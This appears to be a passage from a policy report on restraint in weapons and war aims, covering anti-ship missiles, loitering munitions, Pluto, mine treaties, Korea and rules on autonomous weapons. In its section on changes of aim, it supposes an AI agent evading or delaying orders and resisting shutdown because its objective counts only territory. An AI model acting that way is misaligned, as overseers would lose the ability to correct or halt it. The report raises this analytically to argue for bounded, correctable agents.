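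Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) quotes Bryan McGrath, a retired officer who trained on the missile, calling it "a weapon we just didn't want to fire". In an all-out war with the Soviet fleet, the Navy might have accepted the danger to merchant ships, but in any lesser conflict a captain would have struggled to get permission to fire. McGrath also disliked the waste, because a missile that found no target was lost, and he had few of them and might have to fight again the next day. Both objections concern a weapon whose search was limited to a fixed class of targets, a set area and the fuel for one flight. Officers still distrusted it because it could not recognize its targets well enough to stay within those limits.

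The Navy retired the missile in 1994, and distrust was only part of the reason. The U.S. Naval Institute, in a 2016 history of the Tomahawk, explains that the fleet could not yet identify and target ships at such distances. But the Soviet fleet had also ceased to be a threat, and the Navy was giving up other weapons designed to fight it. The naval history blog Naval Gazing (2019) attributes the cancellation of a longer-range version of the Harpoon, another anti-ship missile, to the end of the Cold War. Submarines lost their ordinary Harpoons too, and CIMSEC's *How the Fleet Forgot to Fight, Pt. 2* reports that the submarine force was considering bringing them back some twenty years later.

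The most telling comparison is with CAPTOR, a mine moored in deep water that released a torpedo when it heard a hostile submarine. It chose its own targets, but Work rates the risk of a mistake as extremely low because it ignored surface ships, there were no civilians under water, and friendly submarines knew where the mines lay. The Navy retired CAPTOR too, although nobody feared losing control of it, so the absence of an enemy was evidently reason enough. Distrust may explain why surface ships lost the much longer-range Tomahawk but kept the ordinary Harpoon, which had a range of only 67 nautical miles.

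McGrath wanted a future missile to have a data link. The land-attack Tomahawk that entered service in 2004 has one, which lets operators give it a new target by satellite during flight. Defense Industry Daily's *Tomahawk’s Chops* reports that such updates are enough to hit moving targets in some circumstances. When the Navy again wanted to strike ships at long range, this time with China in mind, it helped develop the Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile, which can fly up to 500 nautical miles. Scharre concludes from a video by the missile's maker, Lockheed Martin, that a person chooses the specific enemy ship before launch. If jamming cuts the link, the missile steers around threats and searches among the ships it finds, but only for the one it was sent to destroy. The Navy thus regained the ability to strike ships at long range without again letting the missile choose its target.

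The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, or LOCAAS, was a small loitering munition conceived after the 1991 Gulf War, in which Iraqi crews fired ballistic missiles and drove away before aircraft could find them. It could fly about 70 miles, search an area of 62 square miles with a laser sensor and attack any vehicle that matched its library of targets. The Defense Department never fielded it because, according to Work, its leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong target was too high, especially in longer searches over larger areas. A data link would have reduced the risk but raised the price and given the enemy something to jam.

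The evidence that the department dropped LOCAAS for lack of control is thin, although it looks like the clearest such case. Work, as a former deputy secretary, uses LOCAAS to show that the department can be trusted with autonomous weapons, and he explains its leaders' worry with a directive that dates from 2012. Yet SpaceWar's *Lockheed Martin Successfully Flight Tests Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System* (2005) reports a test in October 2005 in which an operator redirected the munition over a data link. The department did not buy this more controllable version either. Price may be part of the reason, because the weapon's appeal was that it would be cheap, and the FAS page on the programme gives a ceiling of $30,000 for each one. Crewed aircraft and remotely operated drones could also hunt for vehicles, and they could bring their weapons home if they found none.

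Israel accepted the kind of weapon that the Americans declined. Its Harpy loiters for two and a half hours and dives on enemy radars without anyone approving the target. Scharre lists Chile, China, India, South Korea and Turkey among the buyers. A radar's transmissions make it much easier to identify than a truck or a ship, which suggests that armed forces object less to a weapon choosing its own target than to it choosing the wrong one.

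### Project Pluto and Burevestnik

From 1957 the United States worked on Project Pluto, a nuclear reactor that would propel a cruise missile. The reactor would heat air coming in at the front, and the expanding air would drive the missile forward at about three times the speed of sound. Because it would not run out of fuel, the missile could have circled over an ocean for days before flying low into the Soviet Union to drop hydrogen bombs. Engineers in Nevada successfully ran a full-size engine for about five minutes in May 1964, but the government cancelled the project six weeks later.

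Gregg Herken's history of the project, *The Flying Crowbar* (1990), shows how hard the missile would have been to handle, test and use. The reactor had too little shielding to be safe near people. On the way to its targets, the missile would have flown low over American allies, producing a damaging shock wave and leaving a trail of radioactive exhaust. Nobody found a good way to test it in flight, because a missile that strayed from the Nevada range might have headed for Las Vegas or Los Angeles. Planners considered tying it to a long cable, or flying it in figures of eight near Wake Island in the Pacific and then sinking it in deep water.

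Pluto could thus have gone out of control and struck the United States before any war began. But by 1964 ballistic missiles were in service that could reach the Soviet Union in half an hour, and there was no known defence against them. If they had failed, the Air Force would have had a strong case for accepting Pluto's dangers.

Russia has since revived the idea. In March 2018 President Vladimir Putin announced Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, which he presented along with other new weapons as a response to American missile defences. In August 2019 an explosion near Nyonoksa, on the White Sea, killed at least five Russian nuclear specialists and briefly raised radiation levels in a nearby city. American officials said it happened while a crew was recovering a Burevestnik from the seabed. In October 2025 General Valery Gerasimov reported that the missile had flown 14,000 kilometres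 in about fifteen hours, and Putin told him to start preparing for deployment.

Russia already has intercontinental missiles, the substitute that made Pluto unnecessary. In 2025 the United States had 44 interceptors designed to stop such missiles, while Russia had several hundred of the missiles, many with more than one warhead. Burevestnik is therefore useful mainly as insurance against much better defences in future, and perhaps as a bargaining chip. The Russian government considered that enough reason to continue the project even after engineers died working on it.

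### The return of the anti-personnel mine

A land mine explodes when somebody steps on it, and unless its makers have built in a timer, it can do so decades after the war has ended. Scharre gives an estimate of more than 110 million mines in 68 countries by the mid-1990s. Mines had killed thousands of civilians, and the resulting campaign led to the 1997 Ottawa Treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines. Lack of control was the main reason for the ban, but many governments could also accept it more easily because few of those that joined expected an invasion. Russia, China and the United States did not join. Finland, which has a border of more than 1,300 kilometres with Russia, did not join until 2012.

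In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines. They said that the military threat to NATO countries bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly, and that their forces needed the flexibility to use any weapon that might help defend the alliance's eastern flank. Two weeks later Finland announced that it also planned to leave. President Alexander Stubb pointed out that Russia was outside the treaty and used mines ruthlessly. The withdrawals took effect in December 2025 for the Baltic states, in January 2026 for Finland and in February 2026 for Poland.

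The mines themselves had not changed. If Finland or Latvia laid mines on its own land, the most likely victims after a war would be its own farmers and children. These governments knew that and judged occupation to be worse. They also had a more controllable substitute, since the treaty permits charges that a soldier sets off on seeing the enemy. But soldiers have to watch over those charges, and small armies with long borders don't have enough soldiers.

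The governments kept some limits. All of them promised to keep observing the laws of war, Finnish ministers said mines would stay in storage in peacetime, and Estonia's defence minister said at first that his country had no plans to acquire any. Norway, which also borders Russia, remained in the treaty. Its foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, argued that weakening the ban would make it easier for warring parties elsewhere to use mines again. Norway's border with Russia is much shorter than Finland's, but the contrast suggests governments still have some choice when they face a threat.

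### What makes restraint last

Harm to a weapon's owner predicts restraint less well than one might expect. Both programmes continued after the deaths at Sverdlovsk and Nyonoksa, and five countries left the Ottawa Treaty despite the prospect of mines in their own fields. It matters more whether a failure hurts the person who decides. A captain who sank a merchant ship with a stray Tomahawk would have had to answer for it, and captains did not want to fire the missile. Soviet officials could hide the evidence of what had killed people at Sverdlovsk.

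Whether a state had a substitute better predicts whether it gave a weapon up. When the United States gave up biological weapons and Pluto, its nuclear-powered cruise missile project, it had nuclear missiles that did the same job more reliably. When it retired the anti-ship Tomahawk, it had aircraft and the Harpoon, and faced no major enemy fleet. Yet the Soviet Union also had nuclear missiles when it expanded Biopreparat, and Russia has them now. The cases differ in whether the government believed the substitute would still be enough against the danger it feared most. Washington believed so in 1964 and 1969, at the height of the Cold War. Moscow did not, because it feared secret American biological weapons and, later, American missile interceptors. Finland trusted its alternatives to mines in 2012 but no longer did in 2025, after three years of war in Ukraine.

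A general sense of threat is therefore not enough to end restraint, but a specific fear can end it within a few years. The case for open-ended agents rests on such a fear, that states which limit their agents will lose wars. None of the weapons that the United States gave up offered an advantage large enough to decide a war. If open-ended agents did, these precedents would be a weak guide to what states would do. If they offered only a modest gain over bounded agents, the anti-ship missile would be the better precedent, and commanders might well refuse to use open-ended agents before any treaty required it.

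## The Korean War and the political limits on military aims

A government chooses its forces' aims as well as their weapons, and it may change those aims during a war. The Korean War of 1950–1953 is a test case for how well a military command copes with such a change. The American government expanded its aim after a victory, scaled it back after a defeat, and dismissed the commander who publicly objected.

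The classic argument for giving governments this power comes from *On War*, by the Prussian general Clausewitz. He starts from something close to the argument from competition. In theory, a side that uses force without restraint has the advantage over one that holds back, so each drives the other to extremes. Real wars seldom go that far, he argues, because they last longer than a single blow and the loser may recover later. Each side can therefore judge how much effort its aim deserves, and a state that wants only one province has no reason to keep fighting after taking it.

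Clausewitz argues that policy should influence a war throughout, because war lasts long enough for people to steer it. He rejects the idea that policy only starts a war, which then runs by its own laws like an exploding mine. It follows that the government sets a commander's objective and may lower it even when the army could achieve more. As the American officer Suzanne Nielsen points out, his argument sets no clear limit to political influence over military operations.

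### From restoring the border to unifying Korea

After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union divided Korea at the 38th parallel. North Korea invaded the South on 25 June 1950. The United Nations Security Council told the North to withdraw and asked member states to help repel the attack. General Douglas MacArthur took command of the UN forces. Minutes in the Truman Library show that President Harry Truman ruled out any action north of the parallel, adding "not yet".

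By September Truman's advisers were preparing for a wider aim. *United States Courses of Action With Respect to Korea* (Lay, 1950), a draft policy circulated by the National Security Council's executive secretary, favoured unifying Korea if this carried no substantial risk of war with the Soviet Union or China. UN forces could go north to destroy the North Korean army, provided neither power had sent in major forces or threatened to. Only South Korean troops would operate near the Chinese and Soviet borders.

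On 15 September MacArthur landed troops at Inchon, far behind the North Korean lines, and the invading army collapsed. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, authorized him to cross the parallel on 27 September. The pressure for a wider mandate came mainly from success, which made unification look easy, and much less from fear of what a rival might do.

MacArthur then widened the mandate himself in late October by removing the restriction on non-Korean troops near the border. According to an official Army history on Korean War Online, the Joint Chiefs objected only by asking for his reasons and did not cancel the order.

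About 80,000 Chinese troops had already crossed the Yalu River, which forms most of Korea's border with China, between mid-October and 1 November. Korean War Online's *The Chinese Take a Hand* reports that neither MacArthur nor Washington knew. China's foreign ministry had given a public warning a few days before the first crossings. Truman later wrote in his diary (Truman Library, 1951) that MacArthur had been "positive" China would stay out. The CIA also thought a full-scale intervention unlikely. American officials saw their advance as the end of a war that North Korea had started, while Chinese leaders saw a hostile army approaching their main industrial region, much as Jervis's security dilemma would predict. A Chinese offensive in late November drove the UN forces out of the North, and in January they lost Seoul for a second time.

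### The dismissal of MacArthur

Truman's government went back to a smaller aim, which Truman (1951) defined in *Truman on Firing MacArthur* as "to repel attack and to restore peace". MacArthur told Congress in a speech that he wanted to bomb Chinese bases beyond the Yalu, blockade the Chinese coast and use Chinese Nationalist troops from Formosa (Taiwan), according to Time's *The Old Soldier*.

In December 1950 the government ordered MacArthur to clear public statements with Washington. On 20 March 1951 the Joint Chiefs told him that Truman was about to announce that the UN was ready to discuss a settlement. Four days later the New York Times published a statement in which MacArthur stressed China's military weakness. On 5 April the Republican leader in the House of Representatives released a letter in which MacArthur had written, "There is no substitute for victory" (MacArthur, 1951, *Message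 from Douglas MacArthur to Joseph Martin*).

Truman dismissed MacArthur on 11 April 1951. In the Truman Library's *Statement by the President* (1951), Truman welcomed debate on national policy but insisted that commanders must follow the policies and directives they receive. MacArthur had largely obeyed the limits on force and never bombed China. He lost his post for publicly trying to change the government's aim, not for the advance that had ended in defeat and killed soldiers on both sides and Korean civilians.

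### Why the limits held

MacArthur told Congress that the Joint Chiefs had shared his views. They denied it at Senate hearings in May, where their chairman, General Omar Bradley, said that a wider war would be the wrong war, against the wrong enemy. In testimony reproduced in the U.S. Senate's *Military Situation In the Far East* (1951), Bradley conceded that bombing Chinese bases would bring a military advantage if the Soviet Union were certain to stay out, but nobody could promise that it would.

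The Joint Chiefs gave further reasons in testimony that stayed classified until the 1970s. Smithsonian magazine's *The Redacted Testimony That Fully Explains Why General MacArthur Was Fired*, an extract from a book by the historian H. W. Brands, describes what they said. The Soviet Union had some 500,000 troops and 85 submarines in the region, enough to make it hard to supply or evacuate the army in Korea. The war in Korea was already using 80 to 85% of the Air Force's tactical capacity. The Air Force chief said that even four times as many aircraft would be "a drop in the bucket" over China.

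China was holding back too. Its aircraft had not attacked American front-line troops, the ports that supplied them or the bases in Japan. American planes were parked wing-tip to wing-tip on a few airfields, and American supplies moved day and night, while Chinese supplies could move only in the dark. George Marshall, the secretary of defense, reported that the Joint Chiefs had concluded that this restraint was worth more to American forces than the bombing they were giving up.

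These witnesses served the government that had just dismissed MacArthur, so they had a motive to defend its policy. But they made their strongest points in secret, and those points were embarrassing to the armed forces. China held back partly because it had only a small air force. The Soviet Union had secretly sent pilots, who flew from Chinese bases and mostly stayed close to the Yalu. American officials knew this and kept quiet, because admitting it openly would have increased the pressure for a wider war.

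The United States had other reasons not to use nuclear weapons. It had a few hundred bombs and wanted to keep them for a possible war with the Soviet Union in Europe. Korea offered few suitable targets, allies strongly opposed using the bombs there, and a strike that failed to stop the Chinese army would have made the weapons less frightening elsewhere. But Truman kept the option open. Days before he dismissed MacArthur, he released nine bombs to the Air Force in case the war spread. The historian Bruce Cumings argues that Truman also wanted a commander he could trust if he decided to use them. If so, Truman was less willing to tolerate an unreliable agent because he might have to give that agent more authority.

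The government sometimes departed from rules that it had written in advance. Lay's draft had recommended air and naval attacks on China if large Chinese forces fought openly south of the parallel. They were doing so by January 1951, but Truman still withheld permission for the attacks. In June 1952, the government relaxed one limit by allowing the bombing of North Korean power stations on the Yalu to put pressure on stalled armistice talks.

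In July 1951 the Joint Chiefs of Staff put the smaller aim into a directive to MacArthur's successor, General Matthew Ridgway, and cancelled all earlier instructions that conflicted with it. Ridgway was to inflict "the maximum personnel and matériel losses" on enemy forces. On its own, this would be an open-ended order. But he could do so only in Korea and the waters around it, and only to bring about a settlement with a border no further south than the 38th parallel. Attacks on Chinese or Soviet territory required the Joint Chiefs' approval.

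### Limited war theory and its critics

American scholars built a theory of limited war on this experience. Robert Osgood, in *Limited War* (1957), defined it as a war for concrete aims that do not demand a state's utmost effort and that a negotiated settlement can satisfy. Bernard Brodie put more weight on means. In *Strategy in the Missile Age* (1959), he argued that a nuclear power has to limit its aims because it wants to keep the war limited, rather than the reverse. Even a modest aim could lead to catastrophe if a state pursued it with every weapon it had.

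Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) how enemies can keep to limits without an agreement. They need a boundary that both recognize and that each expects the other to recognize. A river or a ban on all nuclear weapons works better than a quota, because no obvious line separates using a few weapons from using a few more. The Yalu was such a boundary. An AI agent that crossed it whenever doing so brought a small local advantage would destroy a limit that also protected its own side.

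Many commanders thought the limits had kept them from winning. General James Van Fleet, who led the American ground forces from April 1951, told the Senate that in June of that year "we stopped by order". Time's *Van Fleet on Korea* reports that he believed he could have taken 200,000 or 300,000 prisoners. The armistice talks then went on for two years, and nearly half of all American casualties came after they began. Brodie also came to think that easing the pressure before the enemy had agreed to terms was a mistake. He objected to how the government pursued its smaller aim, whereas MacArthur rejected the aim itself.

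Complaints about political limits on the military returned during the Vietnam War. From 1965 to 1968, American pilots bombed North Vietnam under rules of engagement that put areas around Hanoi, the port of Haiphong and the Chinese border largely off limits. For two years, they also could not attack the main fighter airfields. Admiral Ulysses S. Grant Sharp, who oversaw the campaign, titled his memoir *Strategy for Defeat*. The American Spectator's *Since MacArthur's Firing 72 Years Ago* extends the complaint to every American war since Korea.

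The historian Mark Clodfelter doubts that heavier bombing would have won the war in those years, because the communist forces in the South needed only about 34 tons of outside supplies a day. China had more than 100,000 troops in North Vietnam at the height of its involvement, so the fear of another Korea was reasonable. Some of the rules probably led to pilots' deaths without making a wider war any less likely, but it is much harder to show that the United States lost the war because of them.

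### What a change of aim requires of an agent

A government may lower its aim even though it wants the same things as before. Suppose, as an invented example, that it values a restored border at 60, a unified Korea at 100, and a wider war at -500. Going north offers an extra 40, so it is worth doing only if it adds less than 8 percentage points to the risk of a wider war. If the government puts that added risk at 3 points in September and 20 in December, it should go north in September and settle for the border in December.

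An agent whose only measure of success is territory ignores the risk of a wider war. An order to stop at the parallel would lower its score by 40 and bring nothing in return, so it has a reason to evade or delay the order, as it would have a reason to avoid shutdown. Its designers could add a penalty for a wider war to its objective, and it would then limit its aims as the risk rose. But they would also have to include the defence of Europe, the support of allies and whatever else the government might come to care about. They would also depend on the agent's own estimate of the risk, which the theatre commander badly misjudged in October 1950. A government that can replace the agent's objective doesn't need to list all its concerns in advance or get the agent to agree to the change.

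This argument favors agents that accept new orders, but it does not by itself rule out ambitious agents. An agent told to gain as much ground as possible would have served Truman well enough if it had reliably stopped when he changed his mind. MacArthur could appeal to Congress and the newspapers, but Truman could replace him within a day.

Governments take time to revise their war aims, however. More than four months passed between the Chinese offensive and MacArthur's dismissal, and nearly eight before Ridgway received his directive. Clausewitz assumed that wars last long enough for someone to steer them. If agents could decide a war in hours, as Alexandr Wang forecast, an open-ended agent might cross the river before the government had met to discuss it. An agent with a bounded mission would stop there without a new order, so limits set in advance become more valuable as wars get faster.

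### Wars for survival

Clausewitz allowed one exception, writing in *On War* (Bibliomania text) that policy could give way entirely to military considerations only in "wars of life and death". The more a war threatens a people's existence, the more closely the government's and the army's aims coincide, and the less the government gives up by fixing the objective in advance.

The Second World War came closest to this. In January 1943 President Franklin Roosevelt announced that the Allies would accept only unconditional surrender from Germany, Italy and Japan. He wanted to assure the Soviet Union that its allies would not make a separate peace, and to keep Germans from claiming, as many had after 1918, that their army had not been defeated. Even this aim had an end point, and the Allies compromised on it. They negotiated an armistice with Italy in 1943, and in August 1945 the United States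 let Japan keep its emperor under the authority of the Allied commander. An agent ordered to fight until Japan accepted every demand might have kept fighting.

The United States could lower its aim in Korea because it cared more about Europe. South Korea's president, Syngman Rhee, had no such reason. He refused to sign the armistice, and in June 1953 he released about 27,000 prisoners in an attempt to wreck it. A leader in his position might well want an agent that his allies could not call off. Yet Rhee eventually agreed not to obstruct the armistice in return for an American defence treaty and aid. A state fighting for survival has the strongest reason to set no limit on its aims, but it may also need to accept terms quickly, and an agent that kept attacking could prevent the settlement it needs to survive.

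## What written military rules require of autonomous weapons

A weapon cannot ask Washington what a doubtful phrase means, as General Ridgway could with his directive, so a government that wants to limit it has to set the limits beforehand, in the weapon's design, the approvals it must pass and the orders of the officer who launches it. Several governments have written general rules for this. The rules are useful evidence of what armed forces want from autonomous weapons, although the officials who wrote them knew that outsiders would read them.

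### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. The revised version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that, contrary to a number of news reports, American policy does not prohibit such weapons. Senior officials have made the argument from competition themselves, saying that the United States may be compelled to develop these weapons if its competitors do.

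Paragraph 1.2.a(1)(b) comes closest to requiring a bounded mission. Testing, training and doctrine must give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within a timeframe and area "consistent with commander and operator intentions". If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. The hypothetical loitering munition from the start of this report had forty minutes to search one valley. If it has found no radar by then, it must stop unless an operator gives it more time, which is impossible if jamming has cut its radio link. But it may keep searching the valley without a link until the forty minutes are up, which suits armed forces that want autonomy because they expect jamming.

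The paragraph sets no maximum time or area, so a commander could choose a month-long search of an entire sea. Read literally, it also limits individual engagements but not the campaign as a whole, so an agent could respect the limits of each attack and keep choosing new ones. Reviewers must verify that the design meets this standard before formal development begins. The checks required before fielding do not repeat the standard, although they do include tests of the weapon's performance under realistic conditions.

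The directive also incorporates ethical principles that the Defense Department adopted for AI in 2020. One of them requires AI capabilities to have "explicit, well-defined uses" and to be tested within those uses throughout their life cycles. An agent whose only order is to "win" would have difficulty meeting this requirement, because testers could not list the situations in which to try it. But a well-defined use can still be open-ended. Engineers could test a weapon ordered to "sink as many enemy warships as possible in this strait," because the order names a place and a kind of target, yet no number of sunken ships would complete the task. The principle excludes vague tasks more than maximizing ones, so the directive restricts maximizing tasks mainly through its time limit.

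Another principle requires the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour. Nobody has to be watching the weapon, since the directive's definition includes weapons without an operator who can override them. The directive also allows some risk, because it defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It leaves officials to decide what is acceptable, so they have to weigh the expected harm from failure against the military gain, as the two rivals did in the worked example.

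### Who must approve a weapon, and which weapons escape

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. A substantial change to the algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures requires new approval. For example, a weapon approved for hunting radars in a desert would have to be reviewed again before it could be used against trucks in a city.

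Weapons that defend bases, vehicles or ships, whether the vehicles and ships are crewed or uncrewed, can skip this review if an operator supervises them and they fire only at equipment, not people. Weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment are also exempt. The department thus relaxed its checks for weapons whose purpose and targets were already narrow.

Semi-autonomous weapons, which may engage only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected, are also exempt from the senior review. A specific group can be a particular flotilla, but not every tank of a given model. LOCAAS, the cancelled munition that searched for any vehicle in its library, would have needed the review. The Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile would not, as long as a person picks the ship before launch. The exemption gives designers a reason to leave the choice of target to a human,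 because doing so spares them two rounds of approval.

The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, mines, unarmed vehicles or systems that are not weapons, such as the planning system whose only instruction was to "win". An agent that breaks into computer networks, or one that drafts campaign plans, is a more likely candidate for an open-ended mandate than a munition with one warhead and a small fuel tank, but the directive's rule on time and area covers neither agent. The department's 2020 principles apply to both, because it adopted them for all its AI.

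### The overdue update and the Senate's draft

In June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the department, in National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, to update the directive within 90 days. The deadline passed in September, and the government had published no new version by late that month, according to Tan (2026) in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a dispatch from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua that relays the Washington Post. Until it publishes one, outsiders cannot tell whether an update keeps the rule on time and area. Congress should still learn of any change, because a 2023 law requires the secretary of defense to describe and explain it to the congressional defence committees within 30 days.

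Congress could also stop the department from changing some of these rules on its own. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2027, which the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. The draft would write the directive's review process into law. It would require weapons to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or terminate, have fail-safe mechanisms that return them to manual control, and record the data and logic behind each choice of target. It would also bar AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, although the committee left out a proposed ban on using AI to target one.

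The same draft urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons, so the committee was not trying to hold them back. The Republican majority accepted provisions that came largely from two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The draft's most useful part may be a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The case for open-ended agents depends on a failure rate p that nobody has measured, and the repository would begin to supply it. Records of targeting logic would also ease the principal-agent problem, because commanders could check afterwards what they had been unable to watch.

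A return to manual control is harder to guarantee, because an operator cannot retake control of a munition that has lost its radio link. A strict reading of the draft would therefore exclude some of the weapons that armies want for jammed battlefields. In June the committee's draft was not yet binding, since it still needed approval from the full Senate, the House of Representatives and the president. Final versions of these acts often differ from what a committee proposed.

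### Britain, NATO and the Political Declaration

Britain's Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, its directive on "dependable" AI, in November 2024. It puts into practice five principles from a 2022 policy statement, one of which calls for clearly defined means of human control throughout a system's life. The statement also requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean supervising the weapon live or setting its operating parameters in advance. On this view, an officer who sends an autonomous weapon on a bounded mission has already exercised control. JSP 936 assigns responsibilities and sends riskier projects to more senior people, but the limits depend on the project.

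NATO's principles of responsible use, part of its 2021 AI strategy, closely follow the American ones. They call for explicit, well-defined use cases and for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the US State Department issued in November 2023, has similar provisions. A year later, 58 states had endorsed it, according to the Congressional Research Service, but Russia and China had not.

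The Declaration covers military AI in general, including the planning systems and cyber agents that Directive 3000.09 leaves out. But it is not legally binding, and neither it nor the NATO principles limit how long or where a system may operate. An earlier version, from February 2023, called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the United States removed that sentence before asking other governments to sign up.

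### Unpredictable weapons and the Geneva draft

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the laws of war, wants a treaty with stricter limits. Since 2021 it has called for bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For all other autonomous weapons, it would limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of use, and require human supervisors who can switch the weapons off in time.

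The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) explains the two limits on targets. A machine that attacks people would have to recognize soldiers who are wounded or surrendering, and the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which a weapon could do so without a serious risk of breaking the law. Among objects, the ICRC would allow as targets only those that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus, by contrast, is a lawful target only while it carries troops, and a weapon launched during that time might not detect that they have left.

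The American government has argued the opposite since 2018, when it wrote that automated targeting can hit military objectives more accurately and with less harm to civilians. Both sides could be right about the same weapon, which might kill fewer civilians on average than soldiers do and still, in any one attack, do something its commander could not have foreseen. The ICRC's ban on unpredictable weapons is based on this second possibility, so it conflicts more than any other rule with open-ended agents, whose main attraction is that they may find means no planner thought of.

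Governments have discussed rules for autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that decide by consensus. Since 2017, most of the discussion has taken place in a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS). The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a negotiating draft dated 18 December, would have prohibited the use of autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the laws of war require.

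The draft also listed measures that come closer to the definition of a bounded mission than any of the national rules do. States should limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements that a weapon may undertake by itself. They should ensure that people can deactivate it in time, or that it destroys or disables itself. They should also prevent it from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning during the mission. That last measure addresses the difficulty in Simon's account of satisficing, in which the chooser's idea of "enough" rises after each success. But the list leaves out the objective, and its measures are worded with "should", which creates no duty.

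### How the Geneva text lost its limits

By July 2026 the draft no longer limited targets to objects that are military by nature. The ICRC urged governments to keep the rest, in particular the requirements that weapons be predictable and reliable. The experts met for the last time from 31 August to 4 September. *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) summarizes a Washington Post report that American and Russian diplomats rewrote the text during the final 15 hours and removed the phrase "predictable and reliable". *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (IANS, 2026), which relays the same report, adds that they removed a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI. The United States and Russia each brought about ten lawyers, and Tan writes that smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes.

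The deletions are odd, because Directive 3000.09 requires rigorous testing for reliability and binds the department to its own ethical principles. The American government may have planned to drop such language at home too, in the update due that month, or it may have been willing to keep the limits as long as it alone could change them. Russia openly took the second position. Its delegate told a preparatory meeting the following week that human control was important but states should decide on its forms and methods, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

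The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, called the agreed report "a monumental result" at the same meeting. Austria's delegate regretted that a few delegations had deleted important paragraphs at the last minute. The report still described what an autonomous weapon is and called for human judgement and control. Türkiye said, according to another United Nations transcript, that the wording on control set no new legal standard and did not require constant direct human control.

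The CCW's review conference in November had to decide what to do with the report. Austria, Brazil and five other countries proposed negotiating binding rules, and a clear majority supported a legally binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed on the last night. At about two in the morning on 21 November, the draft mandate was to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

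Løvold, who works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, blames both powers, but Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, names only Russia as having blocked formal negotiations. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also reports that governments agreed to develop a possible accord by 2028 without committing themselves to binding rules. China, which has its own narrow definition of unacceptable weapons, had asked in September only for a mandate that everyone could accept.

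The table compares what the documents would limit. "Defined use" means that a system must have a stated purpose, which may still be open-ended.

| Document | Objective | Area | Time | Targets | Means | Way to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Defined use | Yes, as the commander intends | Yes, as the commander intends | Checked in senior review | No | Yes |
| Senate committee draft (June 2026) | No | Through the review | Through the review | Through the review | No AI decision to launch nuclear weapons | Yes |
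| British policy and JSP 936 | Depends on the project | Depends on the project | Depends on the project | Depends on the project | Depends on the project | Defined means of human control |
| NATO principles (2021) | Defined use | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Political Declaration (2023) | Defined use | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| ICRC position | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, and never people | Scale of use | Yes |
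| Geneva draft (December 2025) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Number of engagements | Yes, or self-destruction |
| Review conference decision (November 2026) | No | No | No | No | No | No |

Almost every document before the November decision calls for a way to stop the system, but none requires the system's objective to have an end. The drafters were thinking of munitions, which run out of fuel and explosives whatever their orders are. Software agents have no such limit, so the missing requirement matters much more for them.

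### How far the rules bind

The main phrase in the American rules is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the government has never fixed what counts as "appropriate". A 2018 white paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, calls it "a flexible term" whose meaning can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. This flexibility is defensible because a missile interceptor and a loitering munition need different kinds of supervision, but it also makes the requirement hard to violate.

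The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The waiver lifts the two rounds of approval but leaves the design standards in place. A weapon covered by a waiver would still have to finish its engagement within the set time and area, or else stop or ask its operator, but officials would not have to check before development that it could do this. Since the defence act for fiscal year 2026, the department has had to tell Congress about each waiver.

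Secrecy makes it hard to know whether the reviews change anything. Senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States is developing lethal autonomous weapons, so the public has no count of approvals and refusals. A law passed in 2024 requires an annual report to the defence committees on approvals and deployments of these weapons until the end of 2029. The report lets legislators check the department's work, but it gives rival states no way to do so, and they would need to see American restraint before they could safely match it.

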